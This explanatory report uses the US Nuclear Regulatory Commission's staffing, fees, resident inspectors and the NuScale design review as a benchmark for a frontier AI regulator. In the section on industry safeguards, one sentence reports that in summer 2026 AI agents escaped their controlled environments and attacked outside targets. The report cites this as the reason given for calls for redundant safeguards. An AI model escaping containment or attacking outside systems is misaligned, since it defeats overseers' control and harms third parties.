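# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, fees and resident inspectors as a benchmark for an AI regulator

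## What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is and why AI policy compares itself to it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and the civilian use of radioactive materials. Its headquarters are in Rockville, Maryland, and it also has a training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and four regional offices. Its 2026 budget pays for about 2,800 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or posts, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year.

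Since 2023, senators, lawyers and researchers have cited the NRC as a model for an agency that would oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how governments might regulate such companies, says there are only a handful and gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. Nuclear power is a natural precedent because it also involves a small number of companies running something complicated whose failure could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

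### The Commission's work

The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the agency's funding request to Congress, divides the agency's work into five functions. Staff write the rules and guidance that nuclear companies must follow. They issue the licenses that companies need to run commercial reactors, make reactor fuel, or use radioactive material in medicine and industry. They inspect the companies that hold these licenses, called licensees, and take enforcement action when they find violations. They study operating experience in the United States and abroad, so that a fault at one plant can lead to a fix at all of them. They also carry out research, which gives the agency a source of technical judgment other than the companies it regulates. About three in five posts are in reactor safety.

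Five commissioners head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* has the President appoint them, with the Senate's consent, to five-year terms, staggered so that one seat comes open each summer. No more than three may belong to the same party. Each has one vote, and three make a quorum. The President picks the chair and may replace the chair at will, but may remove a commissioner from office only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress designed these rules to keep any one President from replacing the whole Commission at once.

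The removal clause has proved weaker than it looks. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chair. No President had fired a commissioner since the agency began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump appoints new chair of nuclear safety agency*. Hanson did not challenge his removal, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' review *With a new chair and full commission NRC enters 2026* (2026), so no court had to rule on it. Ho Nieh, whom Trump designated as chairman in January 2026, promised senators at his confirmation hearing to keep the agency's decisions independent. He is the first commissioner to have worked as a resident inspector, an NRC employee whose permanent workplace is a nuclear plant, according to his official NRC biography, *Chairman Ho K. Nieh*.

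### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was created in 1946 and at first worked mainly on weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies and made the growth of a commercial industry an urgent national goal. From then on, according to the NRC's short history of its origins, the AEC was responsible for building weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation.

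The second and third jobs conflicted. An official whose agency wants more reactors has a reason to be lenient about their safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said AEC rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The AEC tried to fix the problem internally by putting regulation under a separate director in 1961 and, in 1963, moving the regulators to a different location from the developers. Neither step resolved the conflict, and in 1973 the AEC itself asked Congress to separate the two roles by law. By then supporters of nuclear power wanted the separation as much as opponents did.

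President Ford signed the act on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy, describes how the other half of the AEC became the Energy Research and Development Administration, which Congress folded into the new Department of Energy in 1977.

Congress found in the act that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest, and in the same sentence it called for adequate "technical and other resources" for each side. People who cite the NRC as a model tend to remember the separation and forget the resources. The resources matter at least as much, because an independent regulator without its own engineers would have had to rely on what the companies told it.

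The separation Congress made in 1974 between regulating and promoting nuclear power still holds, but the NRC is changing. Since January 2025 its mission statement has described it as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis reads the new wording as keeping the NRC a non-promotional safety regulator with a sharper focus on speed. In May 2025 the President ordered a reform of the agency. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its rules on licensing and overseeing reactors, for existing plants as well as new ones. Anyone who proposes copying the NRC now has to specify whether they mean the agency of the past few decades or the one that emerges from this overhaul.

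### Who has to prove what

A company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to run it, and in both cases the company must show that the reactor is safe. If it fails to convince the NRC's reviewers, it gets no license, even if the reviewers cannot show that the reactor would fail. By contrast, a company may sell most products until somebody shows that they are dangerous.

The company meets its burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough to build or run. In outline, a reactor's safety case lists the accidents that could happen, describes the equipment that would stop each one, and provides calculations and tests to show that the equipment would work. Any of these steps can contain a mistake that only a specialist would notice. For example, the list may omit an accident, or a calculation may rest on an assumption about how water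 behaves in a pipe that is true at one pressure but not at another.

Even when the company bears the burden of proof, the government still needs experts, because the regulator has to judge the company's argument. Congress provided for this in 1974 when it gave the new NRC a research office and transferred AEC research staff to the agency for "confirmatory assessment", the regulator's own check on what a company claims.

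*From Principles to Rules* applies the same reasoning to AI. Because most of the relevant expertise is in private industry, the paper favors letting developers work out adequate safety practices while regulators gather information from them, hire their own experts and consult independent specialists to fill remaining gaps. This is a sensible way to start with a small staff, but it relies heavily on the outside specialists and works only if enough of them do not depend on the developers for their income.

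### From licenses to a commission for AI

The comparison reached the US Senate on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified about the risks of AI (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). Senator Lindsey Graham said "you just can't go build a nuclear power plant", because the NRC governs how companies build plants and licenses them. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency issuing the license should be able to take it away. Gary Marcus, a professor who testified alongside Altman, wanted a cabinet-level organization and a safety review before any wide release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of drugs.

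IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency and preferred that existing regulators police particular uses of AI, though she conceded that some tools might need a license. Senator Chris Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Few people took up that point afterwards, but it is important because somebody has to employ the people who do the checking, whether or not there is a new agency.

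Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined legislation based on the idea that September. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which the policy database AGORA reproduces, proposed requiring developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would need programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Congress never enacted the framework.

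Researchers were more wary of licensing than the senators were. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that licensing would burden the developers of that year's systems more than the danger justified, and that it should be reserved for models that might threaten public safety on a large scale. The paper suggested that those models might need a license for development as well as for release, which would let the regulator see what was coming and adapt its rules sooner.

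Altman's position had shifted by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and urged Congress to keep doing what had worked for so long. Fortune (2025) described his testimony as very different from that of 2023. Researchers kept the idea of licensing but shifted their focus from the license itself to the safety case behind it, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual approach. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs, the computations that produce a new model. Later they might have to submit a safety case for a run, covering the capabilities they expect, the security of their information and their plans for testing. In time a regulator might have to approve certain runs in advance.

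*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and would require the safety case before development starts. It draws on the Federal Aviation Administration for certification, the FDA for control over development and the NRC for accident prevention. Accident prevention here means safeguards that a developer builds in, such as cutting a system off from outside networks or stopping a model from being copied out of the company's computers.

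*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of this literature, finds that the NRC is used as a potential blueprint for overseeing AI systems through development, testing and deployment. One proposal in the survey would have developers show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, a principle its proponents call "affirmative safety". The survey also lists deep technical expertise within the regulator and audits by private firms as requirements. The papers describe what developers must submit in more detail than who would review it.

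In September 2026 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed an AI commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, which opens with the NRC. The commission would have perhaps five members and the power to investigate, make rules, demand reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein was undecided ("not clear") on licensing and industry funding, two defining features of the NRC. He also doubted that Congress could still make such a body independent, since the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, with few exceptions. He thought the commission could probably get, at most, a public promise from the President not to fire its members without cause, which no court would enforce and which is modest protection after Hanson's removal.

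Others want the AI industry to behave more like the nuclear power industry, whichever agency regulates it. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, made this case in The Atlantic in the fall of 2026. He called for layers of redundant safeguards, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster, after AI agents had escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets that summer.

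In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative to the NRC model: an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and a government commission supervises. Companies would submit their models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) examined the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* and found that the scarcest resource would be people able to test frontier systems in a scientifically valid way, most of whom now work for private companies. A regulator modeled on FINRA would therefore still need skilled staff, although an industry body might find it easier to pay them.

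The main objection to the nuclear comparison is that reactors are few, physical and well understood, while AI models are numerous, easy to copy and hard for even their developers to understand. Nguyen and colleagues add that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled, and that a certificate is of little use if the system changes after it is issued.

### What a head count can measure

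Staff numbers and budgets measure what a government puts into regulation. How much safer the public becomes is far harder to observe. Serious reactor accidents are rare, so a decade without one may owe more to careful operators, or to luck, than to the number of inspectors. For fiscal year 2027, the NRC has requested 196 fewer posts than it had in the 2026 budget, a reduction it attributes partly to efficiencies it expects in licensing and oversight. The head count alone does not show whether those efficiencies are real or whether safety will suffer.

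Staff numbers can show that a regulator is too small for its job, but even one with two thousand people might do the work badly. Twenty people, however able, cannot review long safety cases from several companies, follow what goes on inside each of them and run their own experiments at the same time. If the law expects all of this from an AI body of twenty, people can use the comparison with the NRC to spot the problem before an accident happens.

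Four parts of the NRC are concrete enough to compare with an AI regulator: its staff, the fees nuclear companies pay to fund most of its budget, its resident inspectors and its research. An AI regulator could have some of these without the others. Sunstein's outline leaves the question of fees open and includes neither resident inspectors nor a research office, while some other proposals would start by placing permanent supervisors in AI companies.

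## The Commission's workforce and the loss of about 500 staff since 2024

Congress let the NRC spend $971.5 million in fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026. The money covered 2,802 posts, at about $347,000 each. That figure includes contractors, travel, computers and offices as well as salaries, so it is a reasonable first guess at what a technical regulator costs per post. An AI regulator would probably cost more, because it would need a lot of computing power to test models.

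### Where the posts are

Almost half of the posts are for work on operating reactors. The table shows the main functions, with figures from the NRC's 2027 budget request.

| Function | Posts used, 2025 | Posts budgeted, 2026 | Posts requested, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors, total | 1,453 | 1,380 | 1,276 |
| Operating reactors: inspection and other oversight | 489 | 485 | 445 |
| Operating reactors: licensing | 379 | 325 | 303 |
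| Operating reactors: research | 114 | 99 | 88 |
| New reactors | 282 | 317 | 306 |
| Nuclear materials and waste | 470 | 463 | 419 |
| Corporate support | 554 | 574 | 542 |
| Inspector General | 50 | 68 | 63 |
| Whole agency | 2,809 | 2,802 | 2,606 |

Most of the operating-reactor posts outside those three rows belong to supervisors and support staff. Licensing for a plant that already runs means reviewing changes its owner wants, such as extending the license or raising the reactor's power. The NRC's work on new reactors, its closest equivalent to evaluating a new AI model, had 317 posts in the 2026 budget.

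About one in five NRC posts is in corporate support, which includes personnel, finance and computing staff. A small AI body inside a larger department can use that department's support staff, so a fair comparison would exclude these posts and start from the NRC's remaining 2,230 or so.

The NRC has asked for $892.3 million and 2,606 posts for 2027. Research on operating reactors would shrink fastest, from the 114 posts it used in 2025 to 88. Oversight would lose 40 posts, leaving 445, or fewer than five for each of the 95 power reactors the agency expects to be running. The request has 18 percent fewer posts than the 2018 budget but only 5 percent less money, because each post now costs more.

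Budgeted posts also overstate how many people the agency has. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), the agency expected to use about 2,450 posts in fiscal 2026, at least 280 fewer than Congress had funded. The 2027 request would therefore cut budgeted posts but still leave the agency room to hire.

### How the agency makes an expert

The NRC has to train many of its own experts because many of its jobs require knowledge of both the nuclear industry and nuclear regulation, and few people learn nuclear regulation anywhere else. Its main program for new science and engineering graduates is the Nuclear Regulatory Apprenticeship Network, which staff described to the commissioners in the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). Apprentices spend three months learning the technical and regulatory basics,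 then five months in each of three jobs, at least one of them in a regional office or at a nuclear site. The agency then places them where it is short of people.

Commissioner Douglas Weaver told senators in May 2026 that people who finish the eighteen-month program are not yet fully qualified, though they can begin to be productive (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The agency has more than 80 technical qualification programs for different kinds of work. Its chief human capital officer, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that until about two years ago it had no agency-wide record of who had completed which. Without such a record, an agency can lose its last specialist in a subject and find out only when an application arrives that needs one.

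The apprenticeship is small compared with the losses. The classes of 2020, 2022 and 2024 produced a total of 71 graduates, while 335 people left the agency in fiscal 2025. The 2026 class has 30 places, the most so far. The NRC now recruits a class every year instead of every other year, as the ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires.

The NRC told Congress that the gap between federal and private pay tends to widen as employees gain experience and transferable skills. As a result, the agency recruits well at entry level and spends heavily on training, but then struggles to keep engineers as they near their "peak external market value". Nuclear companies can offer higher salaries, faster raises, signing bonuses and payments tied to project milestones. The NRC has told Congress that it cannot match them dollar for dollar.

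However, the pay gap existed for years without causing mass departures. Attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, averaged around 7 percent over the past two decades, according to Golder. FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report* describes an earlier audit in which the agency's Inspector General called the NRC "effective at retaining staff", partly because it offered telework and flexible schedules. In 2025 the agency brought its employees back to the office. In exit surveys since then, departing staff have most often cited telework, stress and pay. Many had apparently accepted lower pay because the job was flexible, and left when they lost that flexibility.

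The same audit found that a third of the staff could already retire, twice the share in the government as a whole. Those eligible could leave without finding another job, so when conditions worsened, many of the agency's most experienced people could go at once.

### Two years of departures

Before the losses began, the NRC grew from 2,686 employees in January 2022 to 2,885 on January 19, 2025, the day before President Trump returned to office, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*, a set of answers to senators' questions. Congress wanted it to grow further, and in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 gave it extra powers to hire and pay the people it would need to license new kinds of reactors faster.

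The new administration froze federal hiring in January 2025. The NRC could still fill posts that were critical to its mission and on a list approved by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. A senior NRC official or the commissioners also had to sign off on each exception. By early June the NRC had advertised three vacancies.

The NRC then lost 112 people through the deferred resignation program, a government-wide offer that put employees on paid leave until an agreed resignation date. The agency let everyone apply and turned nobody down for holding a critical job. Those who accepted included the general counsel, eight resident inspectors, and specialists in reactor systems, soil and rock engineering, and groundwater. The NRC told senators that it had given most of their duties to other staff and dropped several low-priority tasks.

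On May 23, 2025, the President signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reorganize, rewrite its regulations and decide on applications within 12 or 18 months, depending on the type. It also called for staff cuts, with a possible exception for new reactor licensing. The agency told senators it planned no layoffs and would shrink as people left voluntarily. In June, the President fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

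The freeze on NRC hiring ended in January 2026. In February, more than eight months after the order, the agency announced its reorganization, which merged offices and removed layers of management. The new structure took effect on June 15. Mike King, the NRC's top staff official, told the commissioners that uncertainty about the plan had been a major source of anxiety for employees.

The NRC's own count of arrivals and departures shows the effect. The figures for 2026 are a projection that the agency made that winter.

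| Fiscal year | Attrition rate | Retirements | Resignations | All departures | New hires | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.8% | 119 | 23 | 189 | 107 | −82 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 115 | 21 | 181 | 133 | −48 |
| 2022 | 9.4% | 157 | 47 | 253 | 209 | −44 |
| 2023 | 7.4% | 117 | 31 | 198 | 280 | +82 |
| 2024 | 7.6% | 124 | 30 | 211 | 279 | +68 |
| 2025 | 12.4% | 179 | 127 | 335 | 105 | −230 |
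| 2026 (projected) | 12.0% | 180 | 120 | 346 | 186 | −160 |

Retirements rose by less than half between 2024 and 2025, while resignations more than quadrupled. The projection for 2026 was too optimistic. By the end of June, with three months of the fiscal year left, 357 people had left the agency and only 72 had joined, according to the NRC's status report.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 people from July 2024 through June 2026, or roughly one employee in six. GAO published the finding in *Nuclear Power* on September 28, 2026. The NRC's own figures are similar, with a net loss of 230 in fiscal 2025 and 285 in the next nine months, for a total of 515. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in sixteen months and added 59. His figure of 510 counts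 permanent staff who left between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, before subtracting new hires.

The hiring freeze reduced the agency's head count nearly as much as the extra departures did, though it drew less attention. At the usual rate of 7 percent a year, about 270 people would have left over Crowell's sixteen months. At its average pace from 2020 through 2024, the agency would have hired about as many, and its size would hardly have changed. Instead, about 240 more people left than usual, and about 210 fewer were hired.

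The agency lost experience as well as staff. About two-thirds of the 510 departures were retirements, and Golder said that many of these people had been at the agency for a long time and knew their subjects deeply. A group of senior leaders left at around the same time. She described the result as a "knowledge vacuum" that put great pressure on the teams and supervisors who stayed.

### New powers the agency hardly used

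The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC three ways to compete with industry for staff. The agency could hire qualified people directly, without the usual competitive procedure, set pay more flexibly, and award bonuses to new recruits and strong performers. By July 2026, two years later, it had used only the bonuses. It had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, about $18,600 each, according to GAO.

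This appears to contradict what the NRC said a year earlier, but the two statements can both be true. When senators asked in 2025 how it was using the new hiring and pay powers, the NRC answered that it had made 27 hires "using direct hire authorities" since October 2024. It had other direct-hire powers besides those in the ADVANCE Act, and it said in its 2027 budget request that it had used "other authorities" for the little hiring it did. The 27 hires probably came under those older powers, in which case the answer was accurate but did not address the senators' question.

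NRC officials told GAO that the reorganization had to come first, and that they also needed a full inventory of the workforce, which depended on a new planning tool. The agency has delayed that tool several times and now aims to have it by the end of December 2026. Planning before hiring is sensible, but the agency lost about 500 people while it planned. GAO also found that the NRC had no measures for judging whether the new powers would help it hire and keep people.

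GAO had raised a similar problem three years earlier in *Nuclear Power* (2023), which reported that the NRC was offering incentives for hard-to-fill jobs without checking whether they prevented staffing gaps. The NRC has been slow to act on GAO's advice more generally. According to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), it had carried out none of the nine recommendations that GAO marked as priorities in May 2025.

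Some obstacles were outside the agency's control. King said that the NRC had increased its retention payments to senior staff and was now running into legal limits on an employee's total pay. But bringing a new employee on board now takes about 100 days, down from about 130 before the freeze.

### Whether a smaller agency can do the work

Supporters of the cuts argue that much of the old work added nothing to safety. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, said at the May hearing that the agency had recently renewed a reactor's license in nearly half the time and at nearly half the cost that had been normal two years earlier. Chairman Ho Nieh told the committee, "We really want to do less with less," and credited the ADVANCE Act with savings of 30 posts in licensing and 40 in oversight. He recalled a review from his earlier years at the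 agency in which staff spent time on a ventilation system that made no difference to the reactor's safety.

Software may also replace some of the labor. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If AI tools take over the searching and drafting, the same number of engineers can review more, but they still have to recognize when an analysis is wrong.

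If Nieh is right, a smaller NRC could maintain the same level of safety and charge the industry less in fees. The agency has finished several big reviews ahead of schedule while its staff shrank, which supports his view, but this is mostly evidence about speed. A review that finished in early 2026 also relied on people whom the agency had trained over many years, some of whom have since retired, so it is weak evidence of how well the agency will work in 2030.

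Crowell said at the hearing that the NRC could meet its tight deadlines because it was handling applications more or less one at a time. He expected several companies to apply at once with different technologies from fiscal 2027 on, and he doubted that the agency would have the right specialists for all of them. According to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he said that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced staff. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester made the same objection.

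Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, worried about mistakes because, in his experience, people make more of them when they have to rush through complicated, connected tasks. A week earlier he had told NRC staff that the workforce was the smallest in well over a decade and that the trend was "untenable". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, credited the agency's recent successes partly to its experienced staff and warned that it could not keep losing them. He also objected to the proposed 24 percent cut in funds for the Inspector General, whose job is to catch problems inside the agency. The Inspector General's office had put reforming nuclear regulation while "ensuring regulatory integrity" first among the agency's challenges for fiscal 2026.

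Both sides agree that the NRC needs to hire. Weaver, who defended the new way of working, said the agency was looking for about 80 people, mostly from outside. Nieh said it was stepping up recruitment. They still disagree about how many experts the agency can do without, and nobody will know until it receives several difficult applications at the same time.

### How much independence remains

The staff losses coincided with changes in how the agency makes decisions. Since February 2025 the NRC, like other independent agencies, has had to send its significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing drafts. The commissioners used to vote publicly on a draft rule before it was published, but they now keep their votes on these rules private as part of internal deliberations.

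Whitehouse also asked about a three-member committee that coordinates the rule changes under Executive Order 14300. Two members are NRC officials, and the third is on temporary assignment from elsewhere. No commissioner attends its meetings. Whitehouse feared a "shadow commission" that might answer to the White House or the Department of Energy. Nieh denied this, saying that the committee managed the project but did not write the rules, and that commissioners could still reject its recommendations. He added that White House reviewers had mostly commented on how the NRC explained its rules and estimated their costs and benefits, and had left the technical substance largely intact.

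Nobody at the hearing described a case in which the White House had changed a safety decision. However, outsiders can no longer see how each commissioner voted, which makes it harder to tell whether that has happened. Hanson's removal also gives a commissioner who disagrees with the President more reason to stay quiet.

Employees also have reasons to be cautious about raising concerns. A staff engineer who thinks a design needs another test may have to delay a decision that the President wants within 18 months. A law that protects commissioners' terms of office cannot easily give a junior engineer the confidence to object. Marzano told senators that the reforms would succeed only if employees still felt able to raise concerns.

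### Pay, hiring and independence at an AI regulator

An AI regulator would face a wider pay gap than the NRC does. The top salary on the federal government's main pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. In June of that year, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, each more than a tenth of what the NRC may spend in a year. A regulator could manage without the very few people who get such offers, but it would need engineers who have trained or tested large models, and those engineers can move between companies easily. The NRC has said that the gap between federal and private pay grows fastest under these conditions.

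The NRC usually fills gaps by hiring graduates and training them, which would suit an AI regulator poorly at first. Frontier models change a great deal in the eighteen months of an NRC apprenticeship, and a new agency has few senior people to teach. It would have to recruit people in mid-career, the group that the NRC finds hardest to keep. Congress would probably have to give it a separate pay scale and raise the limit on total pay. Authority to award bonuses would not be enough, because senior staff would soon reach the same limit that King described.

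An AI regulator would not have to rely on pay alone to keep its staff. The NRC kept attrition near 7 percent for two decades while industry paid more, and its employees valued flexible work enough to leave when they lost it. An AI regulator could offer the same flexibility and let staff study models from several companies, which no single developer can do. It would still lose people, but perhaps slowly enough to replace them.

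The NRC had two years to try direct hire under the ADVANCE Act and did not, which suggests that Congress should check whether an agency uses the powers it receives. A new AI agency would start without a personnel office that knew how to use unusual hiring rules, and would need one early. It would also need a simple public count of offers made, offers accepted and people lost.

Independence is the hardest part to secure. Companies pay for most of the NRC's budget, and the law was supposed to protect its commissioners from removal without cause, but a government-wide hiring freeze still applied to its inspectors and engineers. A law creating an AI regulator could exempt its technical posts from such freezes, especially those funded by industry fees, and could let it withhold mass resignation offers from staff it cannot replace. A President might still find ways around those protections, but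 they would cost little and would address what happened in 2025.

A small agency would need such protections more than the NRC did. The NRC lost one employee in six and still had more than 2,000. If an AI regulator with fifty staff lost the same share, it would lose eight or nine people, possibly including everyone who knew how to test a model for one kind of danger.

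## Reviewing one reactor design: the NuScale application

NuScale Power, a company in Portland, Oregon, designs small reactors that a factory could build and ship to a plant. In its first design, each reactor, or module, would have produced 50 megawatts of electricity, about a twentieth as much as a large new reactor. Twelve modules would have shared one pool of water. Water circulates through a module without pumps, because hot water rises. If something goes wrong, valves open and the core cools without electricity or an operator's help. NuScale's design was the first the NRC received that needed no safety-grade power supply.

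NuScale applied for a design certification, which approves a reactor design without tying it to a particular site. The commissioners adopt the certification as a rule, and a company that later wants to build the reactor can rely on that rule without arguing the settled points again.

### Before the review began

NuScale began talking to the NRC in April 2008, according to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2023), which is critical of the project. The company first expected to apply in 2012 but applied on December 31, 2016, after more than eight years of talks in which NRC staff learned how the design worked. In 2012 NuScale gave the staff a list of where its reactor would not meet the rules in the usual way.

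Introductory meetings are free, but once the discussion turns technical, the NRC charges for every hour its staff spend. NuScale's bill for these early talks was more than $11 million for 43,000 hours, according to the trade blog Atomic Insights (*History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*). In setting its fees, the NRC assumes that a full-time employee does 1,481 hours of direct work a year. By that measure, the talks took 29 person-years of staff work before NuScale applied.

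The NRC then checked whether the application was complete enough to review. It accepted the application in March 2017, less than three months after receiving it, and set a 42-month schedule. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that important work was still unfinished at that point. NuScale had not completed its piping design. It had also not finished testing one part of the emergency cooling valves, and had left that part out of the design it described in early meetings. When the test results arrived during the review, NuScale had to change the valves, and the NRC had to revisit work it had already done.

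### Questions, audits and outside experts

The NRC divided the review into six phases.

| Step | Completed |
|---|---|
| Application accepted | March 2017 |
| 1. Preliminary evaluation and written questions | April 2018 |
| 2. Draft evaluation, with a list of open issues | July 2019 |
| 3. Advisory committee reviews the draft | July 2019 |
| 4. New draft with no open issues | December 2019 |
| 5. Advisory committee reviews the new draft | July 2020 |
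| 6. Final safety evaluation report | August 2020 |

The NRC sent most of its written questions, called requests for additional information, in the first phase. The company's answers become part of its application, according to the NRC's *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the NuScale US600 Design*. The NRC wanted each answer within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 and met that deadline about 70 percent of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest problems, so they delayed the most important chapters.

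Staff also carried out audits, reading the company's calculations and test records in an electronic reading room. An audit lets an engineer understand a problem before deciding what the company must formally put on the record. NRC staff later concluded that many audits had gone well, but that they had sometimes sent formal questions first when it might have been better to start with an audit and see which questions remained.

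According to NuScale Power, the application ran to more than 12,000 pages, with 14 separate reports on particular methods or features and over 2 million pages of supporting material for audits. Nobody reads all of that, so the NRC gave each chapter to specialists in its subject, who decided which calculations to look at closely. Their subjects included accident analysis, reactor physics, materials, structures, electric power, control systems, radiation protection and human factors (how operators use the controls). Lawyers and project managers worked with them.

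Because the work was divided this way, reviewers did not always know how much their own part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, and some put a lot of effort into minor points. For example, staff reviewing the chapter on electric power could not judge how good the power supply had to be until their colleagues had established that the reactor would survive without it.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created, also examined the design. It meets largely in public, questions both the company and the NRC's staff, and gives the commissioners its own opinion. It wrote 28 letters in the first NuScale review.

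### What a review costs

NuScale says the NRC spent 115,000 hours on the first phase alone. That is 78 years of one person's work, or about 70 people working full-time for thirteen months. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives total hours for six completed design certifications, excluding the talks that came before them. The table converts those hours into years of work, and into dollars at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour.

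| Six design certifications | Staff hours | Full-time years | Cost at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 108,000 | 73 | $34 million |
| Average | 179,395 | 121 | $57 million |
| Highest | 257,104 | 174 | $82 million |

The first of the six phases of NuScale's review took more hours than the smallest of these reviews took in total, so NuScale's total was probably well above the minimum.

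NuScale spent far more than the regulator. It put the cost of developing the information for its application at over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor, about eleven times the hours in an average NRC design review. Checking a safety case takes much less work than making one, but it still takes more than a hundred person-years of skilled labor.

The NRC did not manage those hours well. It gave NuScale a schedule but no estimate of the hours it would be billed for, and it overran its internal estimates without noticing early enough. Its software did not compare the hours each group of specialists had used with the work the group had finished. For the last phases, managers made detailed estimates and checked them by hand every two weeks, and the staff stayed within them.

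NuScale complained afterwards that each applicant faced a heavier burden than the last, whether or not the NRC's new positions made reactors safer. It asked for a formal way to appeal the staff's reading of a rule. The NRC refused, saying that a company could already take a dispute to senior managers or to the commissioners, and that a new process would take up more of both sides' time. NuScale's complaint had some basis, since the NRC's staff agreed that they had spent time on points that mattered little. But the company had also caused much of the extra work by applying with an unfinished design.

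### The steam generator problem

The NRC listed 29 "highly challenging issues" during the first review. One concerned the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water into steam that drives the turbine. In NuScale's design, the water boils inside long coiled tubes while hotter water from the reactor flows around them.

The flow of water and steam through a narrow tube can become unstable. If slightly less water enters, it boils sooner, the extra steam changes the resistance in the tube, and after a short delay the flow surges back. Engineers call this density wave oscillation. Over time the surges can wear out the tubes, which keep the reactor's radioactive water separate from the steam that goes to the turbine.

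NuScale had not shown that its tubes would withstand this, and in 2020 the advisory committee was still concerned. The NRC's staff recommended approving the design, but the approval would not cover the strength and leak-tightness of the tubes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. It also would not cover a shield wall or possible leaks from a gas monitoring system. Anyone who wanted to build the reactor would have to resolve all three issues first. The commissioners certified the design on those terms in January 2023.

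By then NuScale had applied again, for a more powerful version, and the oscillations were an issue again. In March 2023 the NRC told the company that it would not begin a detailed review until it received the missing information about them. NuScale supplied it in July. In the NRC's *Acceptance for Docketing of the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application* (2023), staff accepted the application but added three more issues, all about the oscillations or the forces they put on the tubes, to the list of the most difficult ones.

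NuScale never proved that the reactor would avoid the oscillations. *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes the solution that the staff and the committee accepted. Operators will watch for the conditions that cause oscillations, keep the total time spent in them under a fixed limit, and inspect the tubes for damage. The first module's startup will provide a further test. This is a reasonable compromise because the damage builds up slowly and inspectors can find it, but it would not have worked for a fault that could cause an accident the first time it occurred.

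### The larger design

NuScale's second design has up to six modules of 77 megawatts each. This time the company asked for a standard design approval. The staff can grant this without a vote of the commissioners, but it is less final than a certification.

| | First design | Larger design |
|---|---|---|
| Application complete | January 2017 | January 2023 |
| Application accepted | March 2017 | July 2023 |
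| Final safety evaluation | August 2020 | May 2025 |
| Months from acceptance to final evaluation | 41 | 22 |
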